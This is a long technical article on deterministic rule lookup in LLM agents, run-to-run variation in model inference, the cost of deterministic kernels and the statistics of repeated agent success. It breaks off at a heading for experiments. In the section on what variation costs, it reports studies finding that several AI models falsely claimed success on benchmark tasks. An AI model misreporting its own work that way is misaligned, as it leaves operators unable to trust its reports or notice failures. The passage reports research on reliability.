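# Deterministic rule lookup in LLM agents: auditability, safety-critical use and the cost of stochastic decisions

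## What rule lookup is and what is claimed for it

Deterministic rule lookup makes decisions with a table. A program describes a case in a standard form, searches the table for an entry with exactly that description, and carries out the action listed there. As long as the table stays the same, the same description always leads to the same action. The method is much older than current artificial intelligence, but it has returned as a possible component of LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions over one or more steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as choosing and ordering the steps, which can be calls to software tools, smaller tasks or robot movements. It lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving among the current uses. An LLM agent usually decides by having the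 model interpret instructions and memories anew for each case, so two runs on the same case can end differently, and it may be hard to find out why afterwards.

### One order, two agents

An agent that books sea freight receives an order for express delivery of hazardous goods, but the port on the planned route has closed. *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026), which presents a framework for agents that learn rules from their own successes and failures, uses the string HAZMAT+PORT-503+EXPRESS for a case like this. For illustration, we assume that PORT-503 means the port is closed and that the agent has met this closure three times before. Two of those orders had other conditions attached and were successfully routed through Ningbo. The third had exactly the same conditions as the present order, and only Hamburg worked.

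One way to keep these lessons is *verbal memory*, which stores them as notes in ordinary language that the agent must find and interpret again each time. When the new order arrives, a search routine looks for notes with similar wording and adds them to the model's prompt. All three notes mention the closure, so all three may turn up, and the model has to work out which one fits by generating text. For each next word or word fragment, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the program then draws one according to those probabilities. This is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely candidates. With two notes pointing to Ningbo and one to Hamburg, the agent may book Hamburg on one run and Ningbo on the next, or it may book Ningbo every time. Shahmansoori calls this the majority-vote trap, in which the agent applies a lesson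 that holds for most cases with the closure to the one case where it fails.

Another agent could keep the same lessons in a *rule store*, a table in which each row links a condition key to an action. The *condition key* is a standardised string of conditions, here HAZMAT+PORT-503+EXPRESS, that identifies the row. With *exact lookup*, the program retrieves a rule only if its key matches the key of the case character for character. The row for this key contains Hamburg, so the agent books Hamburg. The program doesn't retrieve the two Ningbo rules, which share a condition with the order, because their keys match only partly.

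The guarantee covers only the step from key to action. Another component must first turn the order into a key, and if it writes HAZMAT for harmless goods, the lookup will consistently return the wrong row. An order with a new combination of conditions matches no row. The agent then needs a *fallback*, which in PRECEPT can be a similarity search, a combination of simpler rules or the model itself. While the table is small, many of the agent's decisions may come from the fallback.

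Programmers and business analysts have used tables of this kind, called decision tables, since the late 1950s. Part of their appeal was that a reader could check them for gaps. Three yes-or-no conditions allow 2³ = 8 combinations, so a missing or contradictory row is easy to spot. Ten conditions allow 1,024, which are better checked by a program. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s went further and chained if-then rules together. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, could display the rules behind its advice when a physician asked for them. The builders of expert systems had to obtain the rules from human specialists and maintain them by hand, which was slow and expensive. A PRECEPT agent instead gets its rules by trying options and storing the ones that worked. It then applies a stored rule much as a programmer would apply a row of a decision table.

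### The wording of the claim

In PRECEPT, Shahmansoori claims that rule lookup makes an LLM agent's decisions auditable and therefore fit for uses in which errors are dangerous. He writes in the impact statement that explicit rule storage "enables full auditability and interpretability, unlike black-box RL policies", and names logistics, healthcare compliance, financial regulation and automated software release as fields for such agents. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. An appendix lists six limitations of reinforcement learning, the last of which is "Inherently stochastic decisions unsuitable for safety-critical applications".

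In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a language model writes rules as Python functions, which then run on thousands of records with no further model calls. The stated advantages are that the same rule gives identical outputs on every run and that a person can inspect and correct the code. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) similarly argues that an auditor can recompute an entry in an agent's memory from its inputs if versioned rule code produced it, whereas a model's summary has no such rule to inspect. The paper still allows model-generated entries if the system signs each one, records the model and its settings, and holds the entry until a person has reviewed it.

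*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines *auditability* for agents as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify decisions and actions during and after execution. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) divide this into five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A rule store helps answer the compliance question because it holds the rule in a form that a person can read. A rule store alone cannot provide "full auditability", because it contains no history of orders, no names of those who approved them, and no protection against someone editing a row afterwards.

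Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* applies the engineering term *safety-critical* to systems whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. IEEE's *Safety Critical* defines the term similarly and adds that such systems face special requirements for their development, their verification methods and the evidence of reliability that developers must produce before deployment.

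The two statements in PRECEPT are not experimental results. Its nine experiments mainly measured how often agents picked the right option and how many steps they took on simulated shipping, booking and software-integration tasks. Both comparison agents used verbal memory. The experiments did not include a reinforcement-learning agent or test whether an auditor could reconstruct a decision.

The word "inherently" is also wrong as a description of reinforcement learning. Training produces a *policy*, a function from situations to actions. A stochastic policy assigns a probability π(*a*|*s*) to each action *a* in situation *s*, and the program draws an action from that distribution. A deterministic policy returns a single action, *a* = μ(*s*). An engineer can make a stochastic policy deterministic by always taking the most probable action. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, Montenegro,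 Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, model the policy during training as *a* = μ(*s*) + ε, where ε is random noise that makes the system try new actions. At deployment the engineer sets ε to zero. They describe this as common practice, and they study it because stochastic controllers are often undesirable, lacking robustness, safety and traceability, a concern close to the one in PRECEPT. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach to tasks with explicit constraints and prove that, under certain assumptions, training converges to the best deterministic policy.

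A policy that learned with a lot of noise may not be the best one once the noise is switched off, while too little noise can slow learning severely or leave it stuck on a poor solution. Engineers also do not always want determinism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that stochastic policies remain central in language modelling and in safety-sensitive exploration because they represent uncertainty and allow controlled sampling.

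Rule lookup still makes it easier for a person to find the cause of a decision, but this advantage has little to do with randomness. A neural network with ε set to zero gives the same steering angle for the same camera image, yet an inspector cannot point to the rule that produced it, as they could point to a row in a rule store.

### Four properties in one claim

The claim treats several properties as though they came together. The table separates four of them.

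| Property | Meaning | In the shipping case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | The same input gives the same output | The same order goes to Hamburg on every run |
| Traceable | A person can name the cause of the decision | An inspector can find the row that led to Hamburg |
| Verifiable in advance | A person can check, before the agent acts, that its decisions will meet a stated requirement | An inspector can confirm that no row sends hazardous goods to a port that bans them |
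| Correct | The decision is right in the circumstances | Hamburg is open and accepts the goods |

A system can be repeatable and still be wrong. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites work by Norman and colleagues on language models that grade other models' answers. Two such judges in production use had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet both showed severe position bias, meaning that the order of the answers swayed the verdict. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes an extreme example, an agent that gives every case the same default verdict. Its verdicts are perfectly reproducible but carry no information about the cases. Stored rules can also go out of date. If Hamburg closes next week, the row will keep returning Hamburg until something replaces it. When Shahmansoori changed the right answers between training and testing, the stored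 rules became, in the paper's words, "confidently wrong".

The reverse also happens. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) had two models carry out two office tasks 100 times each. On a contract-sorting task, Gemma-3-27B succeeded in at least 97% of runs, but only 56 of the 100 runs left a record identical to the most common one. Much of the difference was in the wording of the model's plans, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another.

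Few auditors would object to that kind of variation, so it matters which part of the behaviour has to repeat. In tests of compliance decisions in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the model Sonnet repeated its decision in 41 of 50 cases but its sequence of tools in only 22. GPT-OSS repeated its sequence more often than its decision, in 46 cases compared with 43. In three cases, it ran the tools in the same order every time but its decision changed.

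A decision can be traced even if it can't be repeated. Suppose the agent with verbal memory books Ningbo, and its log records the order, the three notes, the model version and the answer. A second run may give Hamburg, but the log still shows what was in the prompt when the model produced Ningbo. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) concludes that an audit has to rest on a record made at the time, because outputs can vary even under settings intended to be deterministic. However, such a log is weaker evidence of cause than a row in a table, because a note can be in the prompt without affecting the answer. The same paper cites Wallat and colleagues, who found that in the settings they studied, up to 57% of a model's citations did not reflect what the model had relied on.

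A decision can have a known cause and still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against explicit policies, acknowledges that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still produce a wrong decision. If someone had entered Ningbo in the HAZMAT row by mistake, an inspector would find the error quickly, but perhaps only after the goods had sailed.

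Verification in advance is the property that matters most for safety-critical uses, because they require evidence before deployment, but it is the property PRECEPT supports least. An inspector can check a fixed table row by row, but PRECEPT adds and deletes rows as the agent works, so a check doesn't cover rules learned after it. Shahmansoori lists formal verification, the use of mathematical methods to prove that a system meets a requirement, as future work. Even then, a proof would be useful only if the requirement were stated correctly. If the port authority's rule about hazardous goods were mistranslated into formal language, a program could prove that every row in the table satisfies a rule the authority never made. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language preserved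 the meaning.

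## How agents' decisions vary between runs, and what that costs

Sampling is the best-known reason the agent with verbal memory may book Hamburg on one run and Ningbo on the next. The decision can also change when the provider updates the model, when tools return new results, or when server load alters rounding errors. Setting the temperature to zero prevents none of these.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

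The probabilities used in sampling start as scores called *logits*, one for every candidate token (a word or word fragment). The program converts the logits *z* into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, Hamburg with a logit of 2.0 and Ningbo with 1.5. At *T* = 1, Hamburg has a probability of 62%, so more than a third of the runs go to Ningbo. At *T* = 0.2, Hamburg has 92%. The formula would divide by zero at *T* = 0, so programs treat that setting as an instruction to take the token with the highest logit every time. In theory, all runs should then be identical.

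A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes asking Qwen3-235B, an open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and receiving 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

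The differences start with how computers store floating-point numbers, which is to keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order in which numbers are added can therefore affect the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

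The order changes from one run to the next because the *batch* changes, which is the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. Engineers often blame the parallel processors of a graphics chip (GPU), which finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the batch's effect with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in the batch, the software divides the sum between two processors, which compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* and then combine the results. If there are four requests, there is enough work to occupy both processors, so one of them adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence.

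The two totals usually differ only in their last digits, if they differ at all. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can decide which one has the higher logit, and every later token then builds on the new choice. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, first one at a time and then at a rate of six per second. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference the next one usually followed almost immediately. The shipping company's choice of port can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

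Estimates of how often this changes the final result vary widely. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang, a widely used program for serving open models, on 1,319 school-level maths problems. Changing only the server load changed 33 of the answers, or 2.5%. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Atıl and colleagues on hosted models, in which the score on a task could differ by up to 70% depending on which of the repeated runs one counted. That is an extreme case, and 2.5% is probably closer to what a user would notice on a single short question. But an agent calls the model many times per task. If each of ten calls had an independent 2.5% chance of coming out differently, about 22% of tasks would contain at least one change.

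An agent's decisions can also change when the provider changes the model or the hardware and software that run it. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove for their deterministic system holds only while the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs stay the same. A company can keep all of these constant if it runs an open model on its own machines. With a hosted model, it controls little beyond the sampling settings and may not find out when the provider replaces a chip or a software library, so an agent that has given the same answer for months could start to give a different one.

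Tools are the remaining source of variation. If a port-status service reports a closure on Monday and a reopening on Tuesday, the agent should book differently on the two days, with or without a rule store. Tool results can also differ because of faults or formatting rather than new facts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults such as failed logins with a probability of 20%, and in separate runs changed field names and date formats. Most of the 15 models they tested kept nearly all of their accuracy. Many were more sensitive when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

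Exact lookup avoids two of these problems, random draws and rounding, because it only compares two strings. A provider's update cannot change a row in the table, but it can change the condition key if a model writes the key.

### Deterministic inference and its price

To make *inference* (running a trained model to produce output) repeatable, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs, or *kernels*, for the three operations that contain long sums. These are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. The new kernels are *batch-invariant*, so they add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

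Using a fixed order slows inference because no single order suits every batch. Splitting each sum between processors creates unnecessary work when the server is busy, while never splitting leaves processors idle when the server has few requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a faster implementation from the same month, but it still slows down every request in a batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable.

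Later systems try to avoid this. Gond and colleagues let the ordinary fast kernels write the text and then recompute a window of recent tokens in a fixed format. If a token differs, the system returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed a correction, and the checks add no overhead for users who do not ask for determinism. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt on its own and then pad every batch to a constant size with dummy entries. This works well on a busy server, but with only one active request and more than 64 places to fill, it is slower than batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues keep several fast kernels and fix only the few settings that would let the batch affect which kernel is chosen. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's technical report on its model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training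 and use, "with minimal performance overhead".

| Source | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU | From 26 to 42 seconds (55 before improvements to the attention kernel) |
| LMSYS | 256 requests to Qwen3-8B | 34% more time on average with the two faster attention libraries |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, one of them deterministic | From 931 to 415 tokens per second for the whole batch in SGLang's deterministic mode |
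| Zhao and colleagues | One generation step for 32 requests | From 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels, 32.6 with their own system |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B on four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token in existing deterministic modes, 1.04 to 1.17 times with their own system |

The rows differ in models, hardware and units, so they don't form a single trend. The last row suggests that an operator of an open model who is willing to tune the system can now get repeatable output, with each token taking 4% to 17% longer.

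The deterministic modes work better for some models than for others. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call inference deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random-number generator always produce bit-identical logits. They tested two configurations each of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, in deterministic mode, varying the batch, the division of the prompt into chunks and the reuse of earlier calculations. They also compared the logits a model produced while generating text with those it produced when given the same text as input.

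On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma-3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test, and neither vLLM configuration matched in any of the 90 comparisons that divided the prompt differently. The chosen tokens may have agreed more often than the logits, because a difference in the last digit rarely changes which logit is highest. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, with a computer-checked proof of determinism. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

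Deterministic inference solves a narrower problem than a rule store, because it makes decisions repeatable only for identical prompts. Two customers rarely describe an order in the same words, and a model that is sensitive to wording may give each a different decision and repeat it on every run. A rule store treats them alike if another component gives both orders the same condition key.

### The arithmetic of repeated success

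Benchmarks usually report *pass@1*, the average share of single attempts that succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, analyse it together with two measures for repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability ρ, then

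pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ and pass^k = ρᵏ.

If an agent handles a certain kind of order correctly nine times out of ten (ρ = 0.9), it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (*k* = 8). The probability that it succeeds in all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so it will make at least one mistake in most series of eight.

The 43% figure applies if the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass@1 is still 90%, but its average pass^8 is also 90%. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and has an 80% chance on the other half, pass^8 is 58%. These agents all have the same pass@1, but the company would manage them differently. It could send the one kind of order that always fails to a human clerk, but it would have to check every order if the failures were scattered.

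Measuring pass^k takes many runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the standard unbiased estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* runs, C(*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*). Four successes in five runs give 6/10 = 60% for pass^2, but five runs are too few to estimate pass^8 this way. Even the success rate ρ is uncertain with five runs. Its standard error is √(ρ(1 − ρ)/*n*), which for ρ = 0.9 is 13 percentage points when *n* = 5 and 3 points when *n* = 100.

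For an average over *M* tasks, Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance

(τ² + *E*[σ²]) / *M*,

where τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks and *E*[σ²] is the average noise from repeating a task a limited number of times. More runs per task shrink only the noise. To learn how an agent would do on tasks outside the benchmark, an evaluator also needs more tasks.

### What studies of repeated runs found

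The study by Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026). Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, a customer-service simulation from which the researchers used the 26 tasks without known errors. They used twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They calculated outcome consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the model's success rate on a task. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the metric is meant to be independent of ability. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

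Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so the variation in those models came from numerical effects like those described above. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, do not offer that setting. They ran at the provider's defaults, so ordinary sampling may explain part of their variation.

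*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined where agents' behaviour varies between runs. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, carried out 19 office tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. These models are at least a year older than the best current ones. The temperature was 1.0, and simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Fewer than 5% of the final messages were identical. The similarity of the arguments fell from 0.72 for clear requests to 0.52 for deliberately vague ones, a larger effect than the choice of model.

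Agents failed more often when their tool sequences varied more between runs. Where the sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Part of this link comes from the scoring, which counted a run as wrong if it left out a necessary tool. Variation in the arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign because many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice". That conclusion does not apply to the shipping agent, because Hamburg and Ningbo would both be arguments of the same booking tool. Two runs could have identical tool sequences and send the goods to different continents.

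*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) covers the most recent models. The study started with five models and later added three newer ones. The researchers ran agents five times on each of 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. They counted the tasks whose results did not all fall into the same band (pass, partial or fail), excluding runs that failed because of the test infrastructure.

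| Model | Tasks that changed band over five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (added later) | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (added later) | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 (added later) | 40% |

These percentages are rough because each model was tested on only 50 tasks. In a separate series, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in the same configuration on the 87 tasks from which the 50 came, and only 25.3% of tasks changed band. Sediqin and colleagues report both results and note that a measurement of stability is itself a sample. Newer models were not consistently steadier. Claude Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5 on Agents' Last Exam but less on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Between 27.3% and 42.4% of Terminal-Bench tasks changed band.

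In the series of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 on all five runs. Its overall pass rate of 19.3% implies that it passed the other 12 about two times in five. If it had had the same 19.3% chance on every task, it would have passed all five runs on about 0.03% of tasks. The actual figure was 13.8%, because the agent passed 12 tasks every time and failed 63 every time. A single successful run would not have shown whether the agent could pass that task reliably.

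Even people find it hard to be right every time. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions meant to be easy for humans, four people independently answered each candidate question, usually in a minute or two. The researchers kept only the questions that at least three people got right. On those 136 questions, 90.8% of individual answers were correct, but all four people were right on only 86 (63%).

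### What the variation costs

An operator can retry when an unreliable agent fails. If attempts are independent and each has a success rate of ρ, a success takes 1/ρ attempts on average, which is 1.1 at a rate of 90% and 2.5 at 40%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that retries are especially unwelcome on long tasks, where each attempt uses a lot of time and computing power. Rabanser and colleagues found that token and compute use also varied strongly between runs, particularly on GAIA, so budgets are difficult to plan.

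Retrying also assumes that somebody notices the failure, and the agent's own report is a poor guide. Sediqin and colleagues reran the benchmark's grading code on 97 tasks and confirmed that Claude Opus 5 had falsely claimed success on 17 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55. The three newer models did so on 4 to 13. Some actions also cannot be repeated safely. A second run may send the same email twice, and it is expensive to bring back cargo that has left for Ningbo.

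Variation between runs also makes software tests less reliable. Developers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes fails when nothing is wrong with the code. If an agent passes each of 20 tests 90% of the time, it will pass all 20 in only 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), so developers will soon learn to ignore failures, including those caused by real defects. Yagubyan recommends that tests check the agent's tool calls instead of its wording, which would remove the most common and least important differences. Real failures are still hard to investigate if developers can't reproduce them, and proving a very low failure rate takes many more runs than ordinary testing.

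Comparisons between products become less reliable for the same reason, and a buyer who compares single runs could easily choose the weaker agent. Sediqin and colleagues cite work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus on 60,000 attempts to repair software, in which an agent's score varied by up to 6 percentage points depending on the run.

An agent whose decisions vary between runs may also treat people unequally. If an airline's agent approves a certain refund claim with probability *p*, two customers with identical claims receive different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% for *p* = 0.9 and 50% for *p* = 0.5. A score of *C* on the outcome-consistency metric of Rabanser and colleagues corresponds to a disagreement rate of (1 − *C*)/2. When the decisions differ, the airline cannot justify this by pointing to a difference between the claims. If the agent runs at temperature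 zero, the decisions may differ because one customer wrote at a busier time of day.

A stored rule fixes this kind of inequality as long as both claims receive the same key, although an unfair rule then harms every customer with that key. A retry does not fix it, because the unlucky customer may never learn that another run would have ended differently.

### What randomness buys

Engineers sometimes want variation, such as the noise that lets a reinforcement-learning system try new actions. LMSYS used its deterministic engine with GRPO, a training method that generates several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers were identical, none would be above average and the model would learn nothing from the question.

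Variation remains useful after training if someone can recognise a good result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 19.3% of its individual runs in the series of 87 tasks, but it passed 24 tasks, or 28%, at least once in five runs. An operator with a reliable test for success could keep the run that worked and gain about eight percentage points for five times the computation. A fully deterministic agent that received the same input again would repeat its failure. Random variation is therefore much more useful for writing code, where automatic tests can reject bad attempts, than for booking ships.

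Another use is voting. Yagubyan cites Wang and colleagues (2023), who found that sampling several chains of reasoning and combining their answers improved accuracy. For example, if there are only two possible answers and each of five independent runs has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right in 99% of cases. Voting can also make decisions more repeatable. Sediqin and colleagues had a model classify 1,078 grading checks by majority vote of three. When they repeated the procedure, the results matched on 96.8% of the checks.

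Voting lowers accuracy if the model picks the wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose the agent with verbal memory picks Hamburg, the only port that works, in 40% of its runs because two of its three notes point to Ningbo. A majority of five runs would choose Hamburg only 32% of the time. Adding more runs would lower that share further, because the majority becomes more likely to match the model's most likely answer. The five runs also use the same notes and model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and real gains from voting are probably smaller than those calculated with the formula.

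There is less evidence that randomness helps creative work. Gond and colleagues state that such work benefits from varied output, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest excluding the consistency of an agent's steps from the score for open-ended creative tasks, but neither study measures the benefit.

Engineers can sometimes have both variety and repeatability. Computers normally produce random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed produces the same numbers. In the system LMSYS describes, each request can carry its own seed. The program uses the seed to compute a random amount for every candidate token, adds it to the token's logit and selects the token with the highest total. The random amounts follow a distribution that gives each token the same chance of selection as the temperature formula does. Different seeds therefore produce different answers, but repeating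 a prompt with the same seed produces the same answer if the model and its configuration have not changed.

A shipping company that records the seed with each order can thus rerun a booking and see the agent choose Ningbo again. Two customers with identical orders but different seeds may still be assigned different ports. Using the same seed for every order would prevent this when the prompts are identical, but if that seed led to a bad choice, every customer who sent that prompt would get it.

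## How exact rule lookup works and how it was tested

A PRECEPT agent reads the port from its rule store instead of interpreting notes to choose one. Fixing a model's seed makes it repeat its choice of port, but the model still bases that choice on its interpretation of the notes.

### From order to action

When an order arrives, a parser picks out the conditions that matter for the decision. By default it uses fixed rules, and it takes the condition codes directly from the task's metadata if they are supplied. The program then sorts the codes alphabetically and joins them with plus signs to form a key. The hazardous-goods order would therefore have the key EXPRESS+HAZMAT+PORT-503, although Shahmansoori prints the codes in a different sequence. Without sorting, the same three codes could produce six keys, which the lookup would treat as separate cases.

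The rule store is a *hash table*. The program computes a number from the characters of the order's key, and this number determines where in memory to look for the row. The program then compares the full key stored there with the order's key, because two different keys can lead to the same place. On average, a lookup takes as long with four million rows as with four, which programmers write as O(1). The number of conditions hardly affects the time either, because the program treats the whole key as one string.

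If the keys match, the agent carries out the stored action. A task without mistakes takes two steps, one to retrieve the rule and one to make the booking. Shahmansoori is not entirely consistent about the model's role. He writes in his discussion of the results that lookup bypasses the model's interpretation and generation. But in the definition behind his theorems, the model must still put the retrieved answer into the correct form, and his worked examples assume that a stored rule leads to the right action 85% of the time. The guarantee therefore extends to the booking only if a program, rather than the model, passes "Hamburg" to the booking tool.

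If no key matches, PRECEPT looks for similar cases. It first compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and it can combine this with a keyword search. As a further fallback it measures how far the condition codes overlap, using the Jaccard similarity:

J(*A*, *B*) = number of codes in both keys / number of different codes in the two keys together.

Suppose the next order is BULK+HAZMAT+PORT-503, which has no row in the table. It shares two codes with the Hamburg rule, out of four distinct codes across the two keys, so the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The search may then suggest Hamburg, which could be wrong for bulk cargo. If the searches do not determine the answer, the model chooses one. PRECEPT can also combine rules for single conditions, but this option is off by default.

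These fallbacks bring back the problem that exact lookup avoids. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested embedding search on facts that differ in one detail, such as how strongly the drug erlotinib inhibits each of two proteins. The search ranked the right fact first in only 20% of queries, no better than a random pick among the similar ones. The paper's own system switches to exact keys when the average similarity among the search results exceeds 0.85, which raised the figure to 100%. PRECEPT works in the opposite order, using similarity search only after it has established that no exact key exists.

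### Where the 94.4% comes from

Shahmansoori supports the case for lookup with a formula for *partial matches*, in which an agent applies a rule that fits some of the conditions but not all. Suppose an agent with verbal memory has to recognise *N* conditions, and it gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all of them right is *p*ᴺ, and the probability that it gets all of them wrong is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Every other outcome is a partial match, so

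P(partial match) = 1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

For *p* = 0.75 and *N* = 10, the chance of a full match is 5.6%, the chance of a complete miss is about one in a million, and the chance of a partial match is 94.4%. The chance of a partial match falls to 76.2% with five conditions and 56.3% with three. With one condition it is zero, because an agent cannot get a single condition partly right. The agent would still get that condition wrong a quarter of the time, so the formula does not measure all errors.

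Shahmansoori calls the assumed value of 0.75 illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. If the agent recognised each condition with 95% accuracy, the figure for ten conditions would be 40.1%, and with 99% accuracy it would be 9.6%.

The corresponding figure for exact lookup is 0% by definition, because a hash table returns either the row with the complete key or nothing. This figure excludes the fallbacks, which allow partial matches, and errors in the key. A parser that recognised each condition with 75% accuracy would write the correct ten-part key only 5.6% of the time, the same rate as for the agent with verbal memory. Lookup has an advantage when the codes come from a more reliable source than a model's reading of the text.

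A related theorem describes how the number of conditions affects performance. *Learning effectiveness*, written α, is the probability that the agent retrieves a learned rule and applies it correctly. For verbal memory the theorem states that

α(*N*) = α(1) · *p*ᴺ⁻¹,

while for lookup α stays the same however many conditions there are. Shahmansoori again picks illustrative values, 0.85 for lookup and 0.50 for verbal memory with one condition. Lookup is then 1.7 times as effective with one condition, 5.4 times with five and 22.6 times with ten.

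The theorem assumes that errors are independent, and Shahmansoori acknowledges that real errors may be correlated. Studies of a related task, following several instructions at once, suggest that they are. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to twelve instructions for a single answer. With eight instructions, the models followed each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. If each instruction had an independent 40.7% chance of being followed, the models would have followed all eight less than 0.1% of the time. Part of the difference comes from averaging strong and weak models.

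The 14 models in *ComplexIF* (2026) solved 33.5% of tasks with one constraint, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. If failures on each constraint were independent, the models would have solved only about 11% of tasks with two constraints and 4% with three. The researchers attribute the gap to task difficulty, since some tasks make every constraint harder to meet and failures therefore occur together. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) adds that the number of requirements is a poor measure of load, because requirements on the same text restrict one another.

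These percentages show that performance can fall with every added condition and still fall much more slowly than *p*ᴺ. They do not apply directly to PRECEPT, because choosing a port is a different task from writing a text to specification. In the shipping example, if a note lists the same codes as the order, the model can also recognise the match as a whole, without recognising each condition separately.

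### The experiments

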